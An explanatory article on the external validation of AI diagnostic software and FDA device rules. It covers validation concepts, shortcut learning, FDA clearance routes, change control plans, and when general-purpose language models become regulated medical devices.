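# External validation of AI diagnostic software and what FDA-style clearance asks of general-purpose models

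## Diagnostic models, validation and device clearance

A diagnostic model is software that uses facts about a patient, such as an X-ray, a blood result, age or symptoms, to estimate whether a disease is present. Older models were short formulas that a doctor could work out on paper. Many newer ones are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples and give no readable reason for a particular score. In medicine, both kinds are expected to undergo external validation before anyone relies on them. This means measuring how well a model performs on patients whose data were not used to build it, preferably at other hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices, so makers usually need its permission before selling it.

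### Building and testing a model at one hospital

A hypothetical company wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. It obtains 60,000 X-rays from one hospital, each with a radiologist's verdict, and sorts the patients into three groups. It trains a neural network on the largest group, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores agree with the radiologists' verdicts. To tune the model, the developers repeat this with different settings, compare the resulting versions on the second group, and keep the best one. Then they freeze the model and run it once on the third group, which they have not used for training or tuning. This test is an internal validation because those patients come from the same hospital as the training data.

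The company sorts its data by patient rather than by image. Otherwise, one person's Monday X-ray could go into training and the Tuesday X-ray into the test, and the network could score well by recognizing that person's anatomy. In *PROBAST+AI*, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) list this fault as data leakage, where information from development slips into the evaluation and inflates the result. They also warn that "validation data" has two meanings. Computer scientists often use it for the data that tunes the model, while medical researchers use it for the data in the final test, so "we validated the model on 10,000 patients" can mean either.

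Four measures recur in such tests:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it leaves unflagged.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or c-statistic) is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia scores higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration is the agreement between estimated and observed risk: among patients with an estimated risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have pneumonia.

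Sensitivity and specificity depend on the score at which the software raises a flag. AUC measures only how well the software ranks patients, so it doesn't depend on that threshold or reflect calibration. Halving every risk estimate would make the estimates badly wrong but leave the AUC unchanged.

A good internal result is useful, but it only shows how a model performs on data from the source used to build it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent", because both come from one source. They also advise against splitting small datasets, because it leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to test it. They prefer resampling methods, which rebuild the model many times on redrawn samples of the full data. For deep networks that take too much computation to rebuild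 repeatedly, they accept a split if both parts are very large.

### Taking the model elsewhere

The pneumonia model may do well at its first hospital for reasons that do not apply at other hospitals. Suppose staff there X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and the model has learned to treat images from that machine as a sign of pneumonia. The held-out images come from the same hospital and follow the same pattern, so internal validation cannot reveal the problem.

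*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures. Researchers trained it on hip X-rays from several sites and measured an AUC of 0.78 on a random held-out set. When they compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, close to chance, which suggests that very little of the original score came from signs of fracture in the bone.

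To look for such problems the company takes its frozen model to new data. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, distinguish the tests by what changes:

- Temporal validation keeps the hospital and moves to later patients. Clinicians who plan to use the model where its makers developed it need this, because patients and practice drift.
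- Geographical validation moves to another hospital, region or country. It matters to any new site, and to manufacturers, insurers and regulators who want to know whether the product works widely.
- Domain validation moves to another clinical context, for instance from adults to children or from an emergency department to a nursing home.

Sources differ on whether temporal validation counts as external. Altman, Vergouwe and colleagues (2009), in *Prognosis and prognostic research*, place it halfway between internal and external because the same staff and laboratories produce both sets of data. De Hond and colleagues count it as external. Under either definition, a test at the same hospital a year later is weaker than a test at a hospital across the country.

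A model used in a new place often becomes poorly calibrated while still ranking patients well. EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying after heart surgery, was developed from data in eight European countries. Altman and colleagues describe a test of it on Australian patients, who were older (41% were over 70, against 27% in Europe) and more likely to have had a recent heart attack. Even so, in three risk groups only half as many died as the formula predicted. It still separated high-risk from low-risk patients. Van Calster and colleagues report figures showing that calibration also worsened over time in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while EuroSCORE's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC showed no steady decline in those years, so anyone watching it alone would have missed the problem. Recalibration, which adjusts the risk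 estimates to local death rates, is easy once someone notices that it is needed.

Moving a model to a new site can change how often its flags are correct, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the pneumonia model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 90 of them and 90 patients without it, so half its flags are correct. In a clinic where only 20 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 18 of them and 98 others, so about one flag in six is correct.

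Radiologists also disagree about the labels used to judge a model. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on just 52. Radiologists at a second hospital may therefore use a different threshold for pneumonia, and some of the apparent drop in a model's performance there may come from the labels.

### How the norm arose

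The expectation of external validation is older than medical AI. It comes from work on prognostic scores, the formulas and staging systems doctors use to estimate how a patient will fare. In *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, Justice, Covinsky and Berlin (1999) distinguished two things that a good score needs beyond accuracy on its original patients: reproducibility, which is accuracy among new patients from the same population, and transportability, which is accuracy among patients from "a different but plausibly related population". They proposed treating the making of the score as a black box and judging only its predictions, so their approach could apply to any system that produces probabilities. A rule for cancer staging passed so easily to neural networks because nobody had to understand how a system worked to test it.

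They also gave the reasoning on which external validation still rests. They likened a score's generalizability to a scientific hypothesis, in that researchers establish it by testing the score in increasingly varied settings, and each success makes success in an untested setting more likely. Because this argument is inductive, it can increase confidence but can't guarantee success, and it assumes that the untested setting is reasonably similar to the tested ones.

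Altman and Royston (2000) asked what it means to validate a model. They wrote that it usually means establishing that the model works satisfactorily for patients other than those who supplied the data, and they suggested assessing statistical and clinical validity separately. A model can predict better than chance and still be too inaccurate to change a treatment. By 2009 Altman and colleagues were stating the need for validation as a rule: "Unvalidated models should not be used in clinical practice". *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, part of a series on research methods, says that on a black-box view, performance on new patients is "arguably all that matters".

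More recently, Van Calster and colleagues have argued that a single external study is only a snapshot, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model for predicting death from covid-19 on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the plausible range for a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths there could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly double it. They think even good results at dozens of sites would not fully guarantee good performance at a new one, and they recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model.

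Collins and colleagues agree that the label "validated" misleads. But they add that an immediate external validation may be unnecessary if the development data are large and representative of the patients the model is for, and the internal validation was sound. A convenience sample from another hospital can be worse than useless. The current norm is therefore less about whether the data are external than about whether the test patients resemble the patients on whom doctors will use the model. Few developers have data that represent those patients so well, so in most cases they still need to test at other hospitals.

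*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Papers must describe where the development and test data came from, how representative they are, and how the two differ in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs. They must also report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can follow every item and still describe a poor model or a poor test of one.

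PROBAST+AI, from Moons and colleagues, is a tool for appraising how a model was developed and tested. It has 16 questions about development and 18 about testing, covering patients and data sources, inputs, outcomes and analysis. Assessors use them to judge separately the quality of development, the risk of bias in the test, and applicability, meaning whether the patients, inputs and outcomes match the use the assessor has in mind. For example, a flawless study of a pneumonia model in adults would have a low risk of bias but poor applicability to a children's hospital. An assessor may rate the risk of bias as low without external validation if the dataset was large, the developers validated the model internally, and there are no other problems. Moons and colleagues name the FDA among the bodies that could use the tool, but it does not bind manufacturers.

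### Permission to sell

Device law sets the binding rules. The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and oversight tightens as risk rises. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the three routes to market. Under the 510(k) route, the usual one for moderate-risk products, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, and the FDA then clears it. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor. Premarket approval is for class III devices, and the maker must supply clinical evidence. "Authorization" covers all three routes. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them by 510(k) clearance and most in radiology, cardiology and neurology.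 The invented pneumonia model would probably take the 510(k) route too, if a similar product was already on sale. Because clearance rests on a comparison with an older device, it doesn't establish that the model works at any particular hospital. Detailed guidance covers how much outside data the FDA expects.

### Models without a single use

Both the research norm and the device rules start from the intended use, which is the purpose a maker claims for the product. Moons and colleagues advise writing down the model's population, outcome, timing, setting and purpose before assessing it. The pneumonia software, for example, is meant to detect pneumonia on the current X-ray of adults who come to emergency departments with a cough, and to prompt the radiologist to look sooner. The rest of the assessment follows from this description, including which hospitals would make a fair test and what counts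 as an error.

The most familiar general-purpose model, or "foundation model" in FDA papers, is the large language model, which learns from enormous quantities of text and responds to whatever a user types. The same model may draft a letter, correct computer code, and explain a radiology report to a worried patient. Its maker specifies no population or outcome, so there is no target group from which to draw an independent cohort and no single sensitivity to report. A company can build a medical product on such a model and give that product a narrow intended use, which makes much of the usual validation process possible again, but only for that product and not for the model's other uses.

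Testing can support two different claims about a model. The first is that it works equally well at another hospital. The task, the kind of input and the definition of an error stay fixed while the patients, equipment and local practice vary, so a developer can gather evidence by testing at more hospitals, as Justice and colleagues described. The second is that the model behaves acceptably on whatever it is given. There is no agreed limit on those inputs, and acceptable behavior covers much more than accuracy. A chatbot could read X-ray reports equally well in twenty hospitals and still give dangerous advice to someone who asks about an overdose. Medical regulators built their rule around the first claim, but much of the worry about general-purpose models concerns the second. How much of the rule carries over to these models, if any, depends on how far evidence for the first claim counts as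 evidence for the second.

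## What the FDA asks of AI diagnostic software and what its files show

Few of the FDA's expectations for external validation are legally binding. The agency describes them most fully in a nonbinding draft, and the binding rules vary by device type. A developer has to determine its product's type, which depends on the intended use, before it can know what testing is required.

### What the law requires

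Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease, apart from some exceptions Congress has made. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an FDA order in the Federal Register about heart-imaging software, explains that any device not on sale before May 28, 1976 automatically falls into class III, the strictest class, however low its risk. It stays there, and needs premarket approval, until the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a product that does not need such approval. Most AI diagnostic software has left class III in one of these ways and is now in class II.

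Medical devices in every class are subject to general controls. The Congressional Research Service's list of these includes registration with the FDA, reporting of adverse events, and the Quality Management System Regulation, whose amended version took effect on February 2, 2026. This regulation covers how a company designs, checks and corrects its products. It isn't specific to AI and also applies to devices such as the powered examination chair in an eye clinic. The FDA generally does not assess compliance with the regulation when reviewing a 510(k), so a clearance is little evidence that a company follows it.

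The FDA addresses test data in its special controls, which it writes for a type of class II device when the general controls cannot provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness on their own. One set, in *Diagnostic Devices* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers software that examines images of the eye for diseases such as diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Another set, added in June 2026, covers software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and comes with a plan for later updates. It is in the eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*.

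| What the maker must do | Retinal diagnostic software | Quantitative imaging software with an update plan |
|---|---|---|
| Source of test data | Test "under anticipated conditions of use" | Use test data independent of the training and development data |
| Accuracy | Report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value for each endpoint | Report objective measures, such as error metrics or sensitivity |
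| Uncertainty | Give a confidence interval for every measure | Include enough cases to estimate performance, with confidence intervals, in important subgroups |
| Variation | Measure how results vary with the user and the camera | Cover subgroups defined by clinical confounders, other illnesses and how the images were taken |
| Training data | No term | Describe the data and how people annotated them |
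| Label | Summarize the tests, patients and clinical setting | Describe the patients and test data, and the situations where the device may fail |

The retinal rule requires makers to report sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. They must also justify any assumption that two images from the same patient are independent evidence. But the rule doesn't require the test clinics to differ from those that supplied the training images. A reviewer could read "anticipated conditions of use" as requiring tests in ordinary clinics like those that will buy the product, which often wouldn't have supplied training images, but the wording doesn't settle this. The eCFR is more explicit about devices that detect strabismus, or misaligned eyes. Makers must test them "in a representative patient population and clinical setting for the indicated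 use". That rule dates from 2016 and doesn't concern AI.

The imaging rule uses the word "independent" but does not define it. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a random split independent, but a maker might still argue that held-out patients from the training hospital qualify. The subgroup requirement probably does more to make companies look for data elsewhere, because a company whose images all come from one brand of scanner cannot estimate performance on the other brands it wants to support.

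Neither rule sets a passing score or a minimum number of hospitals. The FDA decides case by case whether the results are good enough for the intended use.

According to the eCFR, makers of software that characterizes lesions on scans must describe the prespecified test protocols and datasets they used to assess whether the device improves doctors' performance in reading the scans. A network with an excellent AUC could fail such a test if radiologists ignore it or follow it mostly when it is wrong.

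### The draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what makers should put in their applications, covers much of what these rules leave open. Even a final version would not bind makers, because the FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mean recommended but not required, and makers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA had still not finalized the draft 21 months later, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that doing so was among the agency's top guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. Even so, the draft is a fair guide to the questions a reviewer will ask, because the FDA based it on its experience of reviewing AI devices.

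The FDA's recommendations on independence are close to the research norm. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the maker should explain why the test data amount to a "robust external validation". The maker should also describe the controls that keep the test data away from the people building the model. In a footnote on data leakage, the agency cites Altman and Royston's 2000 paper and the 2019 version of the appraisal tool that Moons and colleagues have since updated. The pneumonia company from the previous section could not meet the recommendation on separate sites with its third group of patients, because they come from the hospital that supplied the training data. It would need X-rays from hospitals that contributed nothing to training or tuning, and its engineers should not see them until the model is final.

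Testing at new hospitals is of limited use if their patients differ from those the software is intended for. The FDA therefore asks how the validation data compare with the intended population in disease severity, other illnesses, age, sex, race, ethnicity, equipment and clinical setting. It generally considers a single site inadequate for this, and gives "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" as an example of what may be appropriate. It also warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because models can be more sensitive to quirks of the data, and because patients and medical practice abroad may differ from those in the US.

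Tests at three hospitals could expose a gross failure, such as a network that works only on images from one type of X-ray machine, but they can't show much about how performance varies across the hundreds of hospitals that might buy the product. The covid-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues describe was tested on 24 cohorts, and the range of plausible results at a new one was still wide.

One reason the FDA gives for wanting different sites resembles the problem with the hip-fracture model. If every melanoma photograph in the training data includes a ruler, a network may learn to treat the ruler as a sign of melanoma, and test photographs with the same rulers will not expose the fault. Testing on more photographs from the same clinic would only make the misleading result more precise.

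The maker also has to justify the reference standard it scores the model against, which is the FDA's term for the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. When that evidence is a clinician's judgment, the application should state how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they had, how the maker resolved disagreements and how much the clinicians varied. These details matter for pneumonia because even expert radiologists often disagree about it. The clinicians who set the reference standard should not see the software's output, and the people using the software in the study should not see the reference standard.

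#### Statistics and missing cases

The FDA wants the maker to set a performance goal for the main accuracy result before the study, then compare it with the lower end of the result's 95% confidence interval. A point estimate above the goal is generally not enough. Suppose the pneumonia company sets a goal of 85% sensitivity and its software flags 90 of 100 patients with pneumonia. The estimate is 90%, but the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the study fails. If the software flags 360 of 400, the estimate is the same but the interval runs from about 87% to 93%, so the study succeeds. If one in ten emergency patients in the study has pneumonia, finding 400 of them takes about 4,000 patients.

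This kind of confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients entered the study. It would be just as narrow if all 4,000 patients came from one unusual hospital.

The FDA also wants makers to fix the analysis plan before the study begins and not to adjust the model in response to the test results. If the version on sale differs from the version tested, the maker should assess how the difference might affect safety and effectiveness.

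Image-quality filters are a less obvious problem. Many products reject images they classify as too poor to read, and these may come from the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Suppose the pneumonia software rejects images from 20 of 100 patients with pneumonia and flags 76 of the remaining 80. The company could report a sensitivity of 95%, although the software flagged only 76 of the 100 patients. The FDA recommends analyzing the rejected cases to check that the filter isn't discarding difficult ones.

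Makers should also break down results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, and by the user's skill where that matters. Unless they make a specific claim about a subgroup, they need only a reasonable number of patients in it, not enough for a statistically firm conclusion. This is understandable, since a firm answer for every age group on every scanner at every site would require an enormous study, but it means that a subgroup table in an application can miss a real weakness. If the software flags 9 of 10 patients with pneumonia at one hospital, its true sensitivity there could easily be 70%.

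#### The doctor and the software together

The FDA has also developed guiding principles called Good Machine Learning Practice. The draft draws on the seventh, which is to focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team" when a person is involved in the decision. The FDA distinguishes standalone tests, which compare the software's output with the reference standard, from reader studies, which compare clinicians working with and without the software. Reader studies usually provide the main evidence for software that helps doctors interpret images. For a more autonomous product, the standalone result may matter more.

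Evidence from reader studies is harder to transfer to other hospitals because the results depend on the readers as well as the software. A hospital may have patients and scanners similar to those at the study sites but employ less experienced radiologists, who might rely more on the software.

The FDA also asks any maker that started from a pre-trained model to identify the data used to train that model, which may be hard for companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model.

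### Updating a device without a new application

The FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay much the same afterward, but makers of machine learning models want to retrain them as data arrive and practice changes. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting a maker include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, and Congress wrote this into law in 2022. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. The agency set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and published the current version in August 2025.

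In the 2024 text, a plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few changes that the maker can verify. By law, the device must also stay within its intended use.

Two of the agency's hypothetical examples show which updates need a new application. In the first, an intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms and release the update without a new application, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The maker then finds that a retrained model can predict instability before it begins. It needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. In the second example, software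 analyzes photographs of skin lesions for primary care providers. The maker can add support for two more smartphones without a new application if the plan covers them and the tests succeed. It needs a new application to support a heat-sensing camera or to offer a version for patients to use themselves.

The patient version could run the same model on the same kind of photograph, but different people would take the picture and act on the answer. The FDA regards those changes as new risks that the existing plan does not address.

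Each update has to pass its own test. The FDA expects makers to keep test data separate from training and tuning data, and to choose test patients who represent the intended population. They should compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Without the comparison with the original, a model could get slightly worse with each update and still pass every time. If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

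Repeated testing on the same patients can inflate a model's measured accuracy, a problem that a single clearance doesn't have. Suppose the pneumonia company tests twenty retrained versions on the same 100 patients with pneumonia, and each version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the twenty would typically score about 95% by chance. Similar models make overlapping errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but choosing the best version still uses the test set for tuning. The FDA asks makers how they keep developers from learning too much about the test data through repeated results, but it does not forbid reuse or limit how often it happens. A company with a steady supply of new patients can avoid this problem by collecting a new test set for each update.

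Plans can also allow different updates at different hospitals. In the FDA's example, software recommends ventilator settings, and its maker retrains it for a particular group of patients at particular sites. Such an update needs to work at the hospital that will use it, so the relevant evidence is data from that hospital. Those data must still be separate from the data used for retraining.

### Why a 510(k) may need so little clinical evidence

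To get 510(k) clearance, a maker generally does not have to run a trial showing that patients do better with its product. It can often show that the product is equivalent to an older device, called the predicate, without following any patient's treatment.

Caption Health had no suitable predicate for its software that measures ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, so it asked for De Novo classification in September 2022. The FDA granted the request in February 2023 and wrote the special controls for imaging software described above. As the agency explains in the Federal Register, the device could then serve as a predicate for others of its type, whose makers can use what it calls the "less burdensome" 510(k) process. These makers don't have to make the whole case for that kind of product again, but they still have to meet the same special controls,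 including the one on independent test data.

According to the FDA, an AI device can be equivalent to an older predicate device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, among other conditions. Depending on the device, the evidence may come from laboratory tests, studies of diagnostic accuracy, studies of patient outcomes or some combination, and the studies can be retrospective. The pneumonia company might collect archived X-rays from three new hospitals, have radiologists label them, and run a reader study on the same images. That could be all of its clinical evidence, and collecting it would not have changed any patient's care.

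Relying on equivalence to a predicate is sensible because, if doctors already know what a certain kind of alert is good for, a second product that produces the same alert with the same accuracy should be about as useful. Repeating a large trial for every competitor would be wasteful. The argument is weaker for learned models than for similar catheters, because two networks can have the same intended use and the same accuracy on one set of X-rays while relying on different features of the image. If one responds to signs of pneumonia and the other partly to signs of a portable X-ray machine, their results will differ at a hospital that uses portable machines differently. Equivalence to a predicate can't show whether this will happen unless the maker has also tested the new model at such hospitals. External data therefore matter more for a cleared AI device than the logic of the 510(k) route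 suggests.

Reviewers could end up seeing even less test data, because the law allows a type of class II device to be exempted from the 510(k) requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that exemptions had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology devices. An exempt product would reach hospitals without the FDA first reviewing its test data.

### What the public files can show

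The number of authorized devices is growing quickly. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 up to December 5, 2025. The Congressional Research Service gave a figure of about 1,450 in June 2026, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total at over 1,600 in September. These sources may not count exactly the same products, so the differences between their totals are only a rough measure of growth.

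The public can read a summary of the application for most authorized devices, but not the application itself. The regulations require a 510(k) summary to be detailed enough for readers to understand why the FDA found the device equivalent, which leaves the maker much discretion over what to include. In the 2025 draft, the FDA recommends adding the size and source of the training and validation datasets, patient demographics, statistical confidence, and how the maker ensured that test data were independent. It suggests that makers could present this in a "model card", a short standard description. Makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They can also file a 510(k) statement instead of a summary.

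A missing entry in a summary is therefore weak evidence about how the device was tested. If a summary names no test hospitals, the company may have tested at one hospital, or at ten and named them only in the confidential application. A count of devices with multi-site tests based on these summaries could therefore be too low. Older summaries are especially hard to interpret because they predate the FDA's recommendation to include these details.

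The gap still matters to a hospital, because its staff cannot judge whether the test patients resembled their own without a description of them, even if the regulator has one. They may find more on the label. For both types of device in the table above, the maker must include on the label a summary of the testing and a description of the patients, so a missing description there is more serious than a thin public summary.

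Lunde searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of studies, and PubMed, an index of medical papers, for studies of devices listed in the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. The search linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results and twelve had peer-reviewed publications. Three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients.

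These figures don't measure external validation. A company can run a sound retrospective test at five new hospitals without registering a trial or publishing a paper, and this search would miss it. Such a search can also miss papers that use a product's earlier name. Lunde's title is fair about patient outcomes, at least as far as public records go, but the figures don't show that makers tested 97.5% of the devices only at the hospital where they built them. The lack of outcome trials also doesn't mean that makers broke the rules, since the FDA does not generally require such trials for a 510(k).

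Lunde also observes that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales in other countries, including poorer ones. The FDA wants validation data that represent American patients and practice, and is wary of foreign data for that reason. A hospital in another country that relies on the clearance is using the evidence beyond what the FDA intended. It assumes that data meant to represent American patients also apply to its own, usually without a regulator asking whether the two populations are alike.

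The public record thus shows only partly how far practice meets the FDA's stated expectation. It is fairly clear that trials of the effect on patients are rare. Tests at independent hospitals may be much more common, but the registries cannot show this and the summaries are not required to report it. A hospital considering a product can ask the vendor which clinical sites supplied data. In its draft, the FDA asks makers to name every such site, so a company that followed the draft will have the list.

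## When a general-purpose model becomes a medical device

The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no obligations to the FDA, even if millions of people ask the model about their health. A company takes on these obligations when it offers the model, or a product built on it, for a medical purpose.

### Intended use and its exceptions

The legal definition of a device, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers products intended to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease as well as those intended to diagnose it. The definition depends on a product's purpose rather than its abilities, so a model is not a device merely because it can recognize pneumonia on an X-ray.

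A disclaimer can't always keep a product from being regulated as a medical device. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's labeling, claims or functionality can bring it under FDA oversight if they suggest clinical decision-making or refer to diseases. For example, a company that prints "not medical advice" at the foot of a page headed "Find out if your cough is pneumonia" would have a weak argument that its product is exempt.

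In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition. The Congressional Research Service lists administrative support, patient records, the storage and transfer of data, and encouragement of a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. A general-purpose model can therefore draft appointment letters for a clinic without becoming a device. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps health care professionals decide what to do for a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and a function has to meet all of them:

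- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

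The FDA reads the condition on images broadly. Any picture becomes a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even a holiday photograph that an app searches for melanoma. The agency also treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result is medical information. The FDA notes that it has regulated products using such inputs for many years, so Congress largely left existing regulation in place. A practical argument for drawing the line at such inputs is that a doctor can check a recommendation drawn from written symptoms against a guideline, but a network's score for an X-ray comes with no steps to check. This argument is incomplete because a radiologist can look at the same X-ray.

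Advice to patients falls outside the exemption because the exemption depends on a trained person checking the software. The FDA says that functions advising patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". But the FDA never reviews many of them, because under its policies of enforcement discretion it chooses not to enforce device requirements for certain low-risk software. The law firm Covington notes that one such policy covers some symptom checkers, and that the boundary between these and regulated decision support for patients still needs clarifying.

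For a language model, independent review is the hardest condition to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device, partly because the maker does not tell doctors whether the development and validation datasets were independent or how the cases were spread across sites. External validation therefore matters even for exempt software, since a maker that does not disclose how it tested a product may lose the exemption, although no FDA reviewer checks the description before the product goes on sale.

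An FDA official said at a town hall in March 2026 that a function using a large language model may meet this condition if it gives professionals enough to review (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A product that displays the guideline passage behind each suggestion has a fair chance of meeting it, and a better chance than one that offers only the model's account of its reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Software for urgent decisions fails regardless of what it displays, because doctors have no time to check it and tend to over-rely on automated suggestions under pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it reads only the patient's record.

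### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on general wellness products. The four conditions, which are set by statute, did not change. The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, exempt software had to offer a list of options. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that critics said this made developers "engineer artificial choice" into their tools. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It has not defined "clinically appropriate".

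McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* points out that the FDA also dropped its earlier statement that risk scores fall outside the exemption. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now reach doctors without review. If it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it is still a device. Researchers first developed the norm of external validation for risk scores of this sort, and it is now the main check on some of them.

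Another new example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA will leave it alone unless it also analyzes the image. STAT's *FDA Announces Sweeping Changes to Oversight of Wearables, AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) took this to be a generative AI tool, but also quoted University of Pennsylvania researcher Gary Weissman, who found it "unclear how generative AI systems fit into this framework". Neither guidance document discusses AI in depth.

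For wellness products, the FDA has shifted its focus from what a product measures to what its maker claims. In 2025 it had treated any estimate of blood pressure as inherently medical. Now a noninvasive wearable can estimate blood pressure for fitness purposes without counting as a medical device, provided it makes no disease claims and doesn't guide treatment. If its numbers look like clinical values, the maker must have validated them. The policy gives a general chatbot limited protection, because its maker can restrict its advertising much more easily than its conversations.

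Commentators disagree about how much this matters. STAT's opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many generative tools that probably needed FDA sign-off before "could reach clinics without FDA vetting". Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, and it is right about the text, since the limits concerning images and patients have not changed. But a language model asked for a diagnosis will often give one answer in prose, so the relaxed rule on single answers suits these models particularly well. The relaxation is also easy to reverse because, as Danzis and Dworkin note, enforcement discretion is policy rather than law, and a later administration could withdraw it.

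### One model sold three ways

Suppose a laboratory sells a chatbot for everyday tasks, built on a general-purpose model that handles text and images. A man with a cough uploads his chest X-ray and asks whether he has pneumonia. As long as the laboratory doesn't promote the chatbot for such questions, it probably has no FDA duties, such as registering, reporting harm to the agency, or testing the model on X-rays from any hospital. If it advertised the chatbot as a way for patients to check their X-rays, it would become a device maker. The decision-support exemption would not apply, because the product would analyze images and advise patients.

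A software company then licenses the model for a guideline assistant. Doctors enter symptoms, laboratory results and the radiologist's written report, and the product lists treatment options beside the relevant guideline passages. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include a very similar list of options for adults with pneumonia symptoms. The company has to decide for itself whether its product meets all four conditions, though it can ask the FDA for a determination. If the product meets them, the company doesn't have to give the FDA any evidence of accuracy, and the product is tested at a new hospital only if the company or a customer wants that.

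Finally, the pneumonia company from the earlier sections uses the model to read X-rays. Its product is a device, so the company must follow the general controls and obtain authorization with test data. Cognita CXR, a real product of this kind, drafts preliminary findings from chest X-rays for radiologists to finalize. It has received a breakthrough designation, which gives a company more FDA feedback during development but not permission to sell. According to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*, the maker reports that radiologists' detection of certain findings improved by 16% to 65% in "internal clinical validation". That phrase doesn't specify whether the test hospitals were separate from those that supplied the training data.

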